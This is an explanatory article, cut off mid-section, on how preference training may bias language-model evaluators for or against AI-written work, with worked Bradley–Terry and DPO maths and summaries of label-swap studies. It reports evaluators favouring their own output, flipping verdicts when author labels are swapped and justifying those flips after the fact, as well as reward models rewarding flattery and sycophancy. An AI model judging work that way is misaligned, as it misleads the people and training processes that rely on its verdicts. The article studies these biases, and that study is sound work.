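# Preference training and bias for or against AI-written work in language-model evaluators

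## Preference training, language-model evaluators and four kinds of bias

Language models mark essays, screen job applications, review computer code and compare the answers of other language models. A model used this way is called an evaluator, or large language model (LLM) judge. Most such models have undergone preference training, in which developers adjust a model using judgements of which of two or more responses is better. This training might lead an evaluator to mark work up or down because an AI wrote it, or because it is labelled as AI-written.

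In a made-up example, a researcher gives an evaluator a 300-word story without naming an author and asks for a mark out of 10. The evaluator gives it 7.4. In fresh conversations, it gives the same story 6.5 under the heading "AI-authored" and 7.7 under "human-authored". An evaluator can give different marks to the same prompt on different runs, so the researcher would repeat each condition many times and average the marks. Any gap that remains can't come from the story, which was the same in every condition.

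Without labels, this evaluator might also score AI-written stories higher than human-written ones that readers consider just as good, so calling it biased against AI may be too simple.

### What evaluators do

In scoring, the evaluator sees one piece of work and returns a number, often by following a rubric, which is a written list of scoring criteria. In pairwise choice, it sees two pieces and picks the better one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also mentions a listwise form, with several candidates at once. In approval, the evaluator answers yes or no to a question such as whether code may go into the product or whether a program may delete a file. Bias looks different in each format. In scoring, it can lower one text's score without changing any others, while in pairwise choice a bias against one text always favors the other.

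*RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that scoring suits jobs that need an absolute mark, such as rubric-based grading and feedback to students. Approval has spread with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made an automated check the default on several plans of its programming agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible and allows the rest, whereas previously a person had to click on each request. Sometimes the same model does the work and checks it, as when coding agents review their own proposed changes (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, *Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026).

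Developers also use evaluators in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes evaluators producing the preference judgements that developers would otherwise buy from people, or supplying rewards directly while another model trains. Scoring answers individually takes less compute than comparing them in pairs. Eight candidate answers need eight scoring calls, but comparing every pair needs 28, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with a pairwise evaluator takes roughly six times as long. Either way, a bias in the evaluator can affect more than a single score, because the model in training learns to produce whatever the evaluator overrates.

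### Base models, post-training and reward models

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and other fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

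Post-training is everything that happens between those two behaviours. It usually begins with instruction tuning: developers show the model many requests paired with good replies, and the model learns to reply. Preference training comes next. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which goes like this:

1. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its hired workers.
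2. Developers use the picks to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a prediction of how much raters would like the response.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

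Raters supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers, so something must connect the two. The usual connection is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can then be any number at all, and the formula becomes:

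P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over many comparisons.

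The reward model learns what raters pick, for whatever reason, and does not measure quality separately. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes the learned reward as at best correlated with the quality developers want, and treats sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy) as the clearest case of reward and quality diverging.

### Four effects

The made-up evaluator now marks two more stories, one by a person and one by the evaluator itself. A different model wrote the story from the opening. A panel of readers who don't know who wrote each story marks all three on the same scale. For now, the panel's mark serves as the measure of quality.

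| Story | How the evaluator sees it | Evaluator's mark | Panel's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person | No author named | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| By another model | No author named | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| By another model | Labelled "AI-authored" | 6.5 | |
| By another model | Labelled "human-authored" | 7.7 | |
| By the evaluator | No author named, pasted in by the user | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| By the evaluator | Placed in the conversation as the evaluator's own earlier reply | 8.5 | |

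The label effect is the change in a fixed text's score when only its stated author changes. Here it is 6.5 − 7.7, or −1.2 for the AI label against the human one. In the blind condition, the evaluator is not told who made the work. Relative to the blind score, the AI label lowers the score by 0.9 and the human label raises it by 0.3. Without the blind score, nobody could tell a penalty for AI from a bonus for people. Pairwise experiments have the same problem. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, show evaluators a human-written and an AI-written passage side by side, with correct labels in one condition and reversed labels in another, and compare how often the AI passage wins in each. Both labels change at once, so the difference combines the penalty and the bonus.

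The origin effect is the gap between an evaluator's scores for unlabelled AI-written and human-written text, beyond what an outside measure of quality explains. The evaluator scores the other model's story 0.8 higher than the person's (7.4 − 6.6), and the panel scores it 0.2 higher (6.8 − 6.6), so the origin effect is 0.6 in favour of AI. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) studies this effect by comparing models' choices with people's.

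Self-preference is a narrower bias, in which an evaluator scores its own unlabelled work above what its quality warrants. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines it as a model rating its own text higher than other texts that human annotators judge equally good. In the table, the evaluator gives its own story 8.0 and the panel gives it 7.1, a difference of 0.9. But the evaluator also scores the other model's story 0.6 higher than the panel does, so only 0.3 of the 0.9 is specific to its own work. The definition doesn't require the evaluator to know that the work is its own. The evaluator may just favour a style that it happens to share, so when no names are visible, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) refers to an affinity for a model's own output instead. In negative self-preference, an evaluator scores its own work too low.

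Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-attribution bias" for an evaluator's more favourable rating of the same action when its place in the conversation implies that the evaluator produced it. Chat software joins all the messages into one long text, with markers that show which parts came from the user and which from the assistant. During instruction tuning, as Lambert explains, the model usually learns to produce only the assistant's parts. A story in the assistant's part is therefore presented, without a label, as something the model has already written. In the table, the evaluator's own story scores 8.0 when the user pastes it in and 8.5 when it appears as an earlier reply, a self-attribution bias of 0.5. Writing "you wrote this" above a story in the user's message adds a label, so its effect on the rating counts as a label effect.

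This evaluator takes 0.9 off a story for the words "AI-authored" and gives unlabelled AI writing 0.6 too much. In a contest between the person's story and the other model's, the AI story wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if the organisers hide the authors. If they print the authors, and the human label is worth the same 0.3 to the person's story, the person wins by 6.9 to 6.5. The same evaluator, judging the same two stories, is therefore biased against AI only when the authors are named. The term "self-disparagement" is ambiguous too. It means scoring work lower than its quality warrants because the work is, or is said to be, the evaluator's own or an AI's, and the claim can't be checked until a writer specifies which. Favouritism, which means scoring work too high for any of these reasons, has the same ambiguity.

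### When a gap in scores is a bias

These calculations all depended on the panel. Without one, it is hard to tell bias from correct judgment, because an evaluator that scores AI stories above human stories may be right that they are better, and a strong model should usually prefer its own answer to a weak model's.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, formalize the problem with the Bradley–Terry formula. They treat an evaluator's score for a response as the response's true quality plus a bias. When an evaluator compares its own response with another model's, the probability that it picks its own then depends on the sum of the quality gap and the bias. An evaluator with a bias of 0.5 picks its own response 62% of the time when the two responses are equally good. An unbiased evaluator whose response is better by 0.5 also picks its own 62% of the time, so the win rate alone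 does not show whether an evaluator is biased. They therefore subtract the win rate that an unbiased judge would give, which leaves 12 percentage points in the first case and nothing in the second. Bias can also be harder to detect when the responses differ greatly in quality. If the evaluator's own response is better by 3, the same bias of 0.5 raises the win rate only from about 95% to 97%.

An unbiased judge is not something researchers can order from a catalogue, and they use three yardsticks in its place.

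Blind human judgements are the obvious benchmark for quality, and may be the best one for matters of style. But they are slow and expensive to collect, and readers disagree. Readers also have their own tastes, so the comparison strictly measures how far an evaluator departs from those tastes. Chen and colleagues save effort by pooling the verdicts of three strong language models. That seems reasonable for self-preference, which concerns whether a model treats its own work differently from how other models treat it. It is much weaker for the origin effect, because if all language models overrate AI writing, the pooled verdict will include that shared bias as if it were quality.

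Mathematics and programming tasks have answers that can be checked objectively, so judging them doesn't depend on taste. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses such tasks to separate legitimate preference, where the evaluator's own answer is better, from harmful preference, where the evaluator picks its own wrong answer over a right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also replaces the evaluator's answer with another model's answer of matching correctness, to see whether the verdict changes. Both methods are of little help with short stories, which have no objectively correct answer.

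Comparing an evaluator's verdicts on the same text under swapped labels doesn't require judging the text's quality, because the quality is identical in both cases. This is the cleanest of the measures, and moving a fixed text from the user's message to the assistant's works on the same principle. Neither comparison can measure the origin effect or self-preference, because nobody can change who wrote a text while keeping the text fixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes about as close as possible. Each evaluator scores its own work and other models' work under true and false labels, in pairs it had rated nearly equal without labels.

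Even a clean label effect doesn't settle whether the evaluator has made a mistake, because authorship can be evidence about the quality of the work. An evaluator that cannot look up an essay's references might reasonably trust them less if it learns that a model prone to inventing references wrote the essay. This defence is weak for the style of a 300-word story, which the evaluator can read in full, and stronger for work whose faults the evaluator can't see.

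Studies of each of the four effects need to establish whether it exists when quality is held constant and whether preference training causes it. An effect can exist without preference training being the cause. For example, base models learn from text by people who already have opinions about machine writing, so they could penalize text labeled as AI-written before any preference training.

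## How preference training could create a bias for or against AI text

In standard RLHF, raters never compare an AI's work with a person's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes drawing both answers from the same instruction-tuned model, and neither answer is labelled with an author. A rater who dislikes machine writing can't express that dislike by choosing between them, because it applies equally to both.

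The Bradley–Terry formula makes the point exact. Suppose a reward model's score for a response is its merit q plus b × a, where a is 1 if an AI wrote the response and 0 if a person did. The number b is the bias, so −1.5 would mean that AI authorship costs a response 1.5 points. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores:

r_A − r_B = (q_A − q_B) + b × (a_A − a_B)

If an AI wrote both responses, a_A − a_B is zero and b drops out of the comparison. If the responses have merits of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 0.73 whether b is 0, −1.5 or −100. The loss is also the same, so training on such pairs doesn't push b in either direction. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding to every score an amount that depends only on the prompt never changes the predicted choices.

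If a person instead wrote the response with merit 1, and b is −1.5, the AI response scores 0.5 against the person's 1, and its chance of winning falls from 0.73 to 0.38. Raters' choices do carry information about b in mixed pairs like this one, and in pairs where the two responses have different author labels.

The cancellation is exact only for a feature that both responses share in full. Both responses are AI-written, but one can sound more like an AI than the other, with more lists, hedges and stock phrases, so raters' tastes in these things do enter the data. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human the tone of responses was in existing preference data, and in one large set of chatbot conversations the preferred responses were less human-like on every topic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models overrate length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, all common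 in AI text, and traces this to imbalances between chosen and rejected responses. If ordinary preference data teaches models anything about AI style, it seems to teach them to favor it.

A zero gradient also leaves b at its initial value, which may not be zero. If a model already marks down AI writing before preference training, ordinary pairs won't correct that bias.

There are still five plausible routes to a bias. One of them favours AI text, and another bypasses preference training altogether.

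### Raters who know the author

The simplest way preference training could bias a model against AI text is through imitation. If raters knew who wrote each response and preferred the human ones, the model would learn the same preference. People do rate text lower when it is labeled as AI-written, so raters could have this preference. But the developer would have to mix human and AI responses and tell raters which are which, and the standard procedure does neither.

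The effect also depends on who sees the names. If the model reads them along with the responses, it can learn to penalise the words "AI-authored", which is a label effect. If only the raters see them, the model can only learn to predict the raters' choices from the texts, so it would learn to mark down AI style, which is an origin effect. Raters may not need the names to recognise AI text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators distinguished human from AI text with an average accuracy of 87.6% across 16 datasets. However, they did not always prefer the human text, particularly when they couldn't clearly identify the source.

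Ordinary preference data does contain one kind of AI label. Lambert lists "As an AI language model…" among the stock phrases of early chat models. If only one of two responses opens with that phrase and the rater finds it tiresome, the response with the AI label loses. An AI wrote both responses, but only one has the label, so the label's effect doesn't cancel out when the two are compared.

### Human text on the winning side

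A developer can also skip the raters and simply declare human text the winner. DPO shows most clearly what a model would learn from such pairs, because it uses the language model's own probabilities as the score:

R(y) = β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, and β is a constant, often 0.1. R is positive if training has made the response more likely. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with R as the score, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)):

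loss = −log σ( R(chosen) − R(rejected) )

Each update then moves the model in the direction of

β × σ( R(rejected) − R(chosen) ) × [ gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected) ]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. The σ term is a weight that shrinks as the chosen text's score rises above the rejected text's. At the start, both scores are 0, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen text by 10 and lowers that of the rejected text by 10. With β at 0.1, the scores become 1 and −1, the weight falls to 0.12 and the loss falls to 0.13.

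These formulas contain no term for quality or authorship. If a phrase is equally common in preferred and rejected texts, training pushes it up about as often as down. But if the rejected texts are AI-written and the phrase occurs in half of them and only a tenth of the human ones, training pushes it down on balance. When both texts answer the same question, their subject matter mostly cancels out, and the model learns from their other differences, including style.

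Post-trained models have an easily recognisable writing style. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as AI-written, but only 9.2% of the base models'. A model that learns to rank responses by such an obvious difference will reduce its loss quickly. The pairs it already ranks correctly then carry less weight in training, which leaves little pressure to learn anything subtler.

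In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that training a fiction reward model on direct comparisons between human and AI stories converged quickly but gave a poor result. They attributed this to the gap in quality and to surface differences. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which a model trained with DPO learned to tell chosen from rejected answers by their reasoning traces, though the aim was to teach it the style of the final answer.

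Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, turns the contrast into a loop. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a dataset of prompts and good answers, y. The current model writes its own answers, y′, and the next version learns to tell the two apart:

loss = log( 1 + exp( −[ λ × log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) ) − λ × log( p_new(y′) / p_old(y′) ) ] ) )

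This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β. The dataset's answer is always preferred over the model's own answer. After each round, the updated model writes the rejected answers for the next one. This procedure probably comes as close as any to teaching a model that its own work is worse.

In practice the lesson is weaker than that. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the process stops only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, so that no feature separates them. Until then, SPIN penalises the writing of an earlier version of the model. Although they describe the dataset's answers as human, their experiments used conversations produced with OpenAI's models. In their own illustration, the winning answer to a question about commuting in Southampton begins "I don't have access to current data", while the losing answer gives precise percentages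 that the model may have invented. Both the winning and losing answers in these experiments were therefore AI-written, as in ordinary RLHF, so AI authorship did not distinguish them.

Other datasets do use real human writing as the preferred text. About 30,000 of the roughly 100,000 pairs that Xia and colleagues built compare a human story with an AI's rewrite of it, with limits on what the AI could change. They assumed that the human version was better and checked this on 20 samples. Dai, Jiang and Deng (2025), in *HLPD*, built a detector by training a model to prefer human text to a machine's revision of the same text. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses human-over-AI pairs to help models evade detectors. In one variant, the AI text was preferred if a classifier mistook it for the human text and the human text for the AI's, which rewards sounding human regardless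 of who wrote the text.

Some of the data meant to make models sound human contains no human-written answers. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) used Llama 3 70B to generate both answers in 10,884 pairs, with a conversational one marked as chosen and a formal one as rejected. In the sample they print, the chosen answer passes on some advice from "my grandma", and the rejected one is a disclaimer that a language model has no personal experiences. *HAL* (2026) likewise ranks only model-written dialogues, using a score for human-likeness. A model couldn't learn from such data that people write better, but it could learn to avoid AI style, and perhaps to avoid admitting that it is an AI.

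Developers also have reasons to avoid human text in preference data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which human-written refusals of unsafe requests were the chosen responses and the model's own replies were the rejected ones. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned them low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on refusals that the model wrote itself had neither side effect. In translation, preference pairs can also favor AI text over human text. Most of the chosen translations in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) came from ChatGPT, and a large share of the human translations were rejected.

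### Optimisation against a reward model

A bias in favour of AI text can arise without any human text in the training data. Suppose raters like tidy structure, and the reward model learns to add one point for each step up a scale of tidiness. The responses in its training pairs are at 1 or 2 on the scale. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model's responses to 4, while human writing stays at 1. The reward model now scores the AI text 3 points higher, which gives it a 95% chance of being preferred to the human text.

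Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, found this pattern in a reward model not trained as a detector. Its scores alone separated GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 92.8%, so a randomly chosen GPT-4 story outscored a randomly chosen human story about 93% of the time. This doesn't show an origin effect, because GPT-4's stories may have been better. Xia and colleagues come closer to showing one. On their benchmark of human-checked preferences, existing reward models did much worse when the preferred story was human-written and the alternatives were AI-written than when all the stories were AI-written.

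The same process could produce self-preference, since a reward model should score text from the language model it helped train above text from other models. Reward models may also start with a bias. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models on responses from eight language models and found that they slightly favoured the output of the base model they were built on.

The reward model is separate from the chatbot that someone later asks for a mark out of 10. RLHF trains the chatbot to write what the reward model prefers, but doesn't train it to judge text. Rafailov and colleagues show that a fully optimised model's probabilities, compared with those of the model it started from, determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The chatbot therefore contains the reward model's preferences in some form, but this doesn't establish whether they affect the marks it gives. The same uncertainty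 applies to a model trained with DPO on pairs of human and AI text.

### Deference to people

Haverals and Martin suggest that RLHF teaches models to treat human judgement as the gold standard, and that evaluators then defer to human authors as well. Training can teach this deference even when raters compare two AI responses, because one response may agree with the user more than the other. If raters reward agreement, the model learns to agree.

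The idea that preference training teaches a general deference to human authors has a weak point, because the training rewards approval from the person in the conversation, not from the person named as a story's author. It seems easier to believe that the evaluator has learned to give users the verdict they expect, and that most users would expect human writing to be better. In that case, the penalty for AI writing should shrink, or even reverse, when the user makes clear that they admire AI writing, whereas a general deference to human authors should persist.

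### Criticism of AI in the training text

Haverals and Martin also suggest a rival explanation, in which the penalty could arise in pretraining. The word "AI" may appear alongside criticism and correction in the training text, so that an AI label later prompts negative language. Haverals and Martin test neither explanation.

The cancellation argument supports the pretraining account, because an association learned in pretraining should survive if ordinary preference pairs can't change it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found similar persistence in other values. They compared 10 openly available reward models, whose values differed according to the base model underneath. When they trained reward models on preference data from different sources and in different amounts, the differences persisted. They studied broad human values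 rather than attitudes to AI authorship, so their results show only that such persistence is possible.

Pretraining more easily explains why an evaluator would mark down text labelled as AI-written than why it would mark down unlabelled AI text. The evaluator can learn to associate the word "AI" with complaints about AI writing. To mark down an unlabelled story, it would also have to recognise the style that people complain about.

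### From a style to a label to the self

If a developer trains a model on pairs in which the human-written text is preferred to the AI-written text, the training directly teaches the model only that text like the AI-written examples is worse. To disparage its own work, the model would have to generalize from this to "text said to be by an AI is worse" or "my text is worse".

What a model learns about style from one AI's rejected texts can also apply to text from other AIs. Dai and colleagues trained only on revisions by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and their detector still worked on text from newer models by several companies. However, the detector used the trained model's probabilities, not its stated verdicts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It found that the quality of the chosen responses affects the results of DPO much more than that of the rejected ones. If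 the same holds here, training would mainly teach a model to write like the people whose texts were chosen, and only secondarily to mark down the rejected texts.

A preference about style would affect how a model judges labelled text only if the model connected that style with the word "AI". Pretraining text that describes AI style would help it make the connection, and so would disclaimers in the rejected texts. Models can also sometimes describe what training has taught them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments on this. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using random weights on various attributes, and the models could report the weights without seeing their own choices. A model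 trained to prefer human-sounding text might likewise be able to state that preference, and might then apply it to a label. That still seems a large step from training on pairs of stories with no authorship labels.

"My text is worse" looks even less likely. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was to make their answers more flattering.

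That suggests that what a model learns about AI text would affect its view of AI assistants in general more readily than its view of itself, and that the word "you" would have the opposite effect. The evidence is indirect, because Blandfort and Pawar asked about conduct and ability, not about the quality of a model's prose. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports better self-knowledge, with models predicting their own behaviour more accurately than other models trained on the same data could. But those models had been trained specifically to predict their own behaviour, which preference training does not do.

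Training can also make what a model learns about itself out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they used to behave. Similarly, by the time a model trained with SPIN has learned to reject its old answers, it is writing different ones.

### What each route predicts

Self-attribution bias is the hardest of the four effects to explain by preference training. The chosen and rejected responses both appear in the assistant's turn, even when a person wrote one of them, so comparing them doesn't teach a model to favor text in that position. Deference to the user is the only route that gives a clear prediction, and it is the opposite of the bias that Khullar and colleagues describe. If a story moves from the user's message to the assistant's, its score should fall because there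 is no longer a person to defer to.

In the table, a plus sign means a bias in favour of work that is labelled as AI-written, is AI-written or is the evaluator's own, and a minus sign means a bias against it. Signs in brackets apply only if the effect spreads, for instance from AI style to the word "AI", or from that word to the assistant's turn. Self-preference means what remains after subtracting the origin effect, like the 0.3 points in the made-up example.

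Three of the routes would produce a penalty on text labelled as AI-written, so finding that penalty does not show which route caused it. Only the pretraining route would produce it in a base model. The hypothetical evaluator, which penalises the label but favours unlabelled AI text, would most easily result from two routes combined, such as criticism of AI writing in the pretraining text followed by optimisation against a reward model.

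| Route | Label effect | Origin effect | Self-preference | Self-attribution bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters know the author and dislike AI | − if the model sees the labels too | − if only the raters see them | 0 | 0 (−) |
| Human text chosen, AI text rejected | 0 (−) | − | − if the rejected text is the model's own, fading as its writing changes | 0 |
| Optimisation against a reward model | 0 (+) | + | + | 0 |
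| Deference to human judgement | − | 0 (−) | 0 | − |
| Criticism of AI in pretraining text | −, already in the base model | 0 (−) | 0 | 0 (−) |

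## The penalty on text labelled as AI-written

Most evaluators mark work down when it is labelled as AI-written, as three of the five routes predict. The size of the penalty depends heavily on the task. In one experiment with literary pastiche, swapping the labels changed about a third of the verdicts. In another, with statements about politics and public health, an AI label changed the average score by less than one point out of 100.

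### One anecdote in 30 styles

Haverals and Martin, who revised their paper in September 2026, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same dull anecdote in 99 styles. A man gets on a bus, argues with another passenger and later gets fashion advice from a friend. They took 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a haiku and a version in Cockney. They then created an AI-written counterpart to each by giving GPT-4 the plainest version and a short instruction, such as to rewrite the story as science fiction.

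Evaluators read both texts and chose the one that better matched the style. In the blind condition, they saw only the labels "Version A" and "Version B". In the second condition, they saw the true labels, which named Queneau and his translator for one text and GPT-4 for the other. In the third, they saw the same labels swapped. Each of the 556 human participants judged five pairs in a single condition. Thirteen language models judged every pair three times in each condition. GPT-4 was not one of them, so no model judged its own work.

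| How often evaluators chose GPT-4's text | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |

All 13 models leaned towards whichever text had the human label, and each leaned further than the people did on average.

The original labels were not evenly matched, because one named Queneau, a celebrated author, and the other used the word "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with "written by a human" against "written by an award-winning AI", and then with "Human-authored" against "AI-authored". The effect was about the same size both times, so Queneau's fame can't explain it.

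The penalty is not specific to GPT-4's prose. In a second study, 14 models each wrote all 30 exercises and judged the work of all 14, giving 17,596 verdicts. The models chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels, a difference of 25.8 points between the two labelled conditions. For individual pairs of evaluator and author, the effect ranged from 70 points in favour of the human label to 6.7 points in favour of the AI label. Each pair had only about 30 verdicts per condition, so 6.7 points is two verdicts, and a few reversals of that size could easily be chance.

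### How evaluators justify the change

One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, but GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 runs when it was labelled as human-written, against 11 of 38 when it was correctly labelled as AI-written. GPT-4o Mini defended the choice by praising the text for leaving out the letter throughout. The human participants chose the faulty version less often when it was labelled as human-written (6 of 33 people, against 12 of 31), though with so few people this difference may be chance.

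Haverals and Martin treat the lipogram as their clearest case, because anyone can check the rule by counting. But language models are notoriously bad at counting letters, so the evaluator may be unable to detect when a text breaks the rule. If it has learned that language models have this weakness, it has some reason to predict that the human kept the rule and the AI broke it, and with true labels that prediction would have been right.

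The models' judgments of the Cockney exercise are harder to excuse, because they could see how each version rendered the accent under both sets of labels. Wright spells out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 mostly adds slang to standard English. With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs and praised Wright's spelling as a serious attempt at the dialect. With reversed labels, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's "nearly incomprehensible".

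To see how common this was, Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second study. In each pair, the same model judged the same two texts, once with true labels and once with reversed ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. Since the net swing was 25.8 points, the choice must have moved towards the text labelled as human in roughly 29% of pairs and towards the text labelled as AI in roughly 3%.

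Three other language models, which did not see the labels, then recorded which criteria each explanation used and which text each criterion favoured. When an evaluator discussed formal rules in both explanations, that criterion favoured a different text in each one 30.1% of the time, compared with only 9% for clarity. The evaluators gave these explanations after choosing, so the explanations are evidence of how evaluators defend a verdict but little evidence of how they reach it.

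### What "2.5 times stronger" means

Haverals and Martin conclude that the models' bias is 2.5 times as strong as people's (34.3 percentage points against 13.7). Percentage points are an awkward unit for this comparison, because the same bias changes a rate near 50% by more points than a rate near 95%. Haverals and Martin also report odds ratios, which avoid this problem. The odds of choosing a text are the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it. The models' odds of choosing GPT-4's text were 0.42 with true labels and 1.79 with reversed ones, an odds ratio of 4.21. For people, the odds ratio was 1.75.

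The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.44 and 0.56, and they fit directly into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the log-odds of choosing a text equal its score minus the other text's score. Let d be the score of GPT-4's text minus the score of Queneau's when neither has a label, and let g be the value of a human label over an AI label. Then:

log-odds with true labels = d − g

log-odds with reversed labels = d + g

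The difference is 2g, because swapping the labels moves the advantage from one text to the other. So g is 0.72 for the models and 0.28 for people. As a check, the blind log-odds should lie halfway between the other two, which predicts a blind rate of 46.5% for the models and 54.7% for people. These are reasonably close to the 49.4% and 55.3% that Haverals and Martin observed.

On this scale the models' effect is 2.6 times as large as people's, so the headline figure survives the change of units. Its interpretation is another matter, because the formula assumes that all evaluators choose with the same amount of randomness. A more general version multiplies the difference in scores by a number s:

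P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (r_A − r_B)))

An evaluator with a high s nearly always picks the text it scores higher, and one with an s near zero picks almost at random. Swapping the labels changes the log-odds by 2 × s × g, and the experiment measures only that product. Suppose a human label is worth the same to people and models, with g = 0.28, but s is 1 for people and 2.6 for the models. The models' log-odds then change by 2 × 2.6 × 0.28, or about 1.46, which is almost exactly what Haverals and Martin found. In that case the models would be as prejudiced as the people but more consistent in their choices.

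Part of the gap may arise because the models choose less randomly than people do. The human figure pools 556 readers with different tastes, and disagreement among them looks the same as randomness. The models' choices were fairly stable across the three runs, with an average consistency score of 0.78, but no person judged the same pair twice, so there is no matching figure for people. In the blind science fiction comparison, the models chose GPT-4's version 78.9% of the time, while people split evenly. That is consistent with the models being less random, but one exercise out of 30 is weak evidence. A fairer comparison would measure how large a difference in quality the label can outweigh for each kind of evaluator.

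The result also depends on who the judges are. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgements from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers compared human texts with texts by ChatGPT, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 on three tasks. In the blind condition, they slightly preferred the AI texts on all three.

| How often workers chose the human text | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | True minus reversed |
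|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased encyclopedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |

In log-odds these swings are 1.38, 1.62 and 1.33, about the same as the 1.44 for Haverals and Martin's models. The tasks and participants differ, as 98% of Haverals and Martin's participants had degrees and most read every day. But if ordinary online workers show a label effect as large as the models', it is hard to argue that language models in general exaggerate a human bias.

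### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, come closer than the pairwise experiments to separating a penalty for AI from a bonus for people, because their evaluators scored one text at a time. They took health questions with answers by human professionals, had GPT-4o write rival answers of similar length and format, and showed each answer under a human or an AI label, whatever its true source. Forty people and eight models rated how far they trusted each answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. The people's average ratings were:

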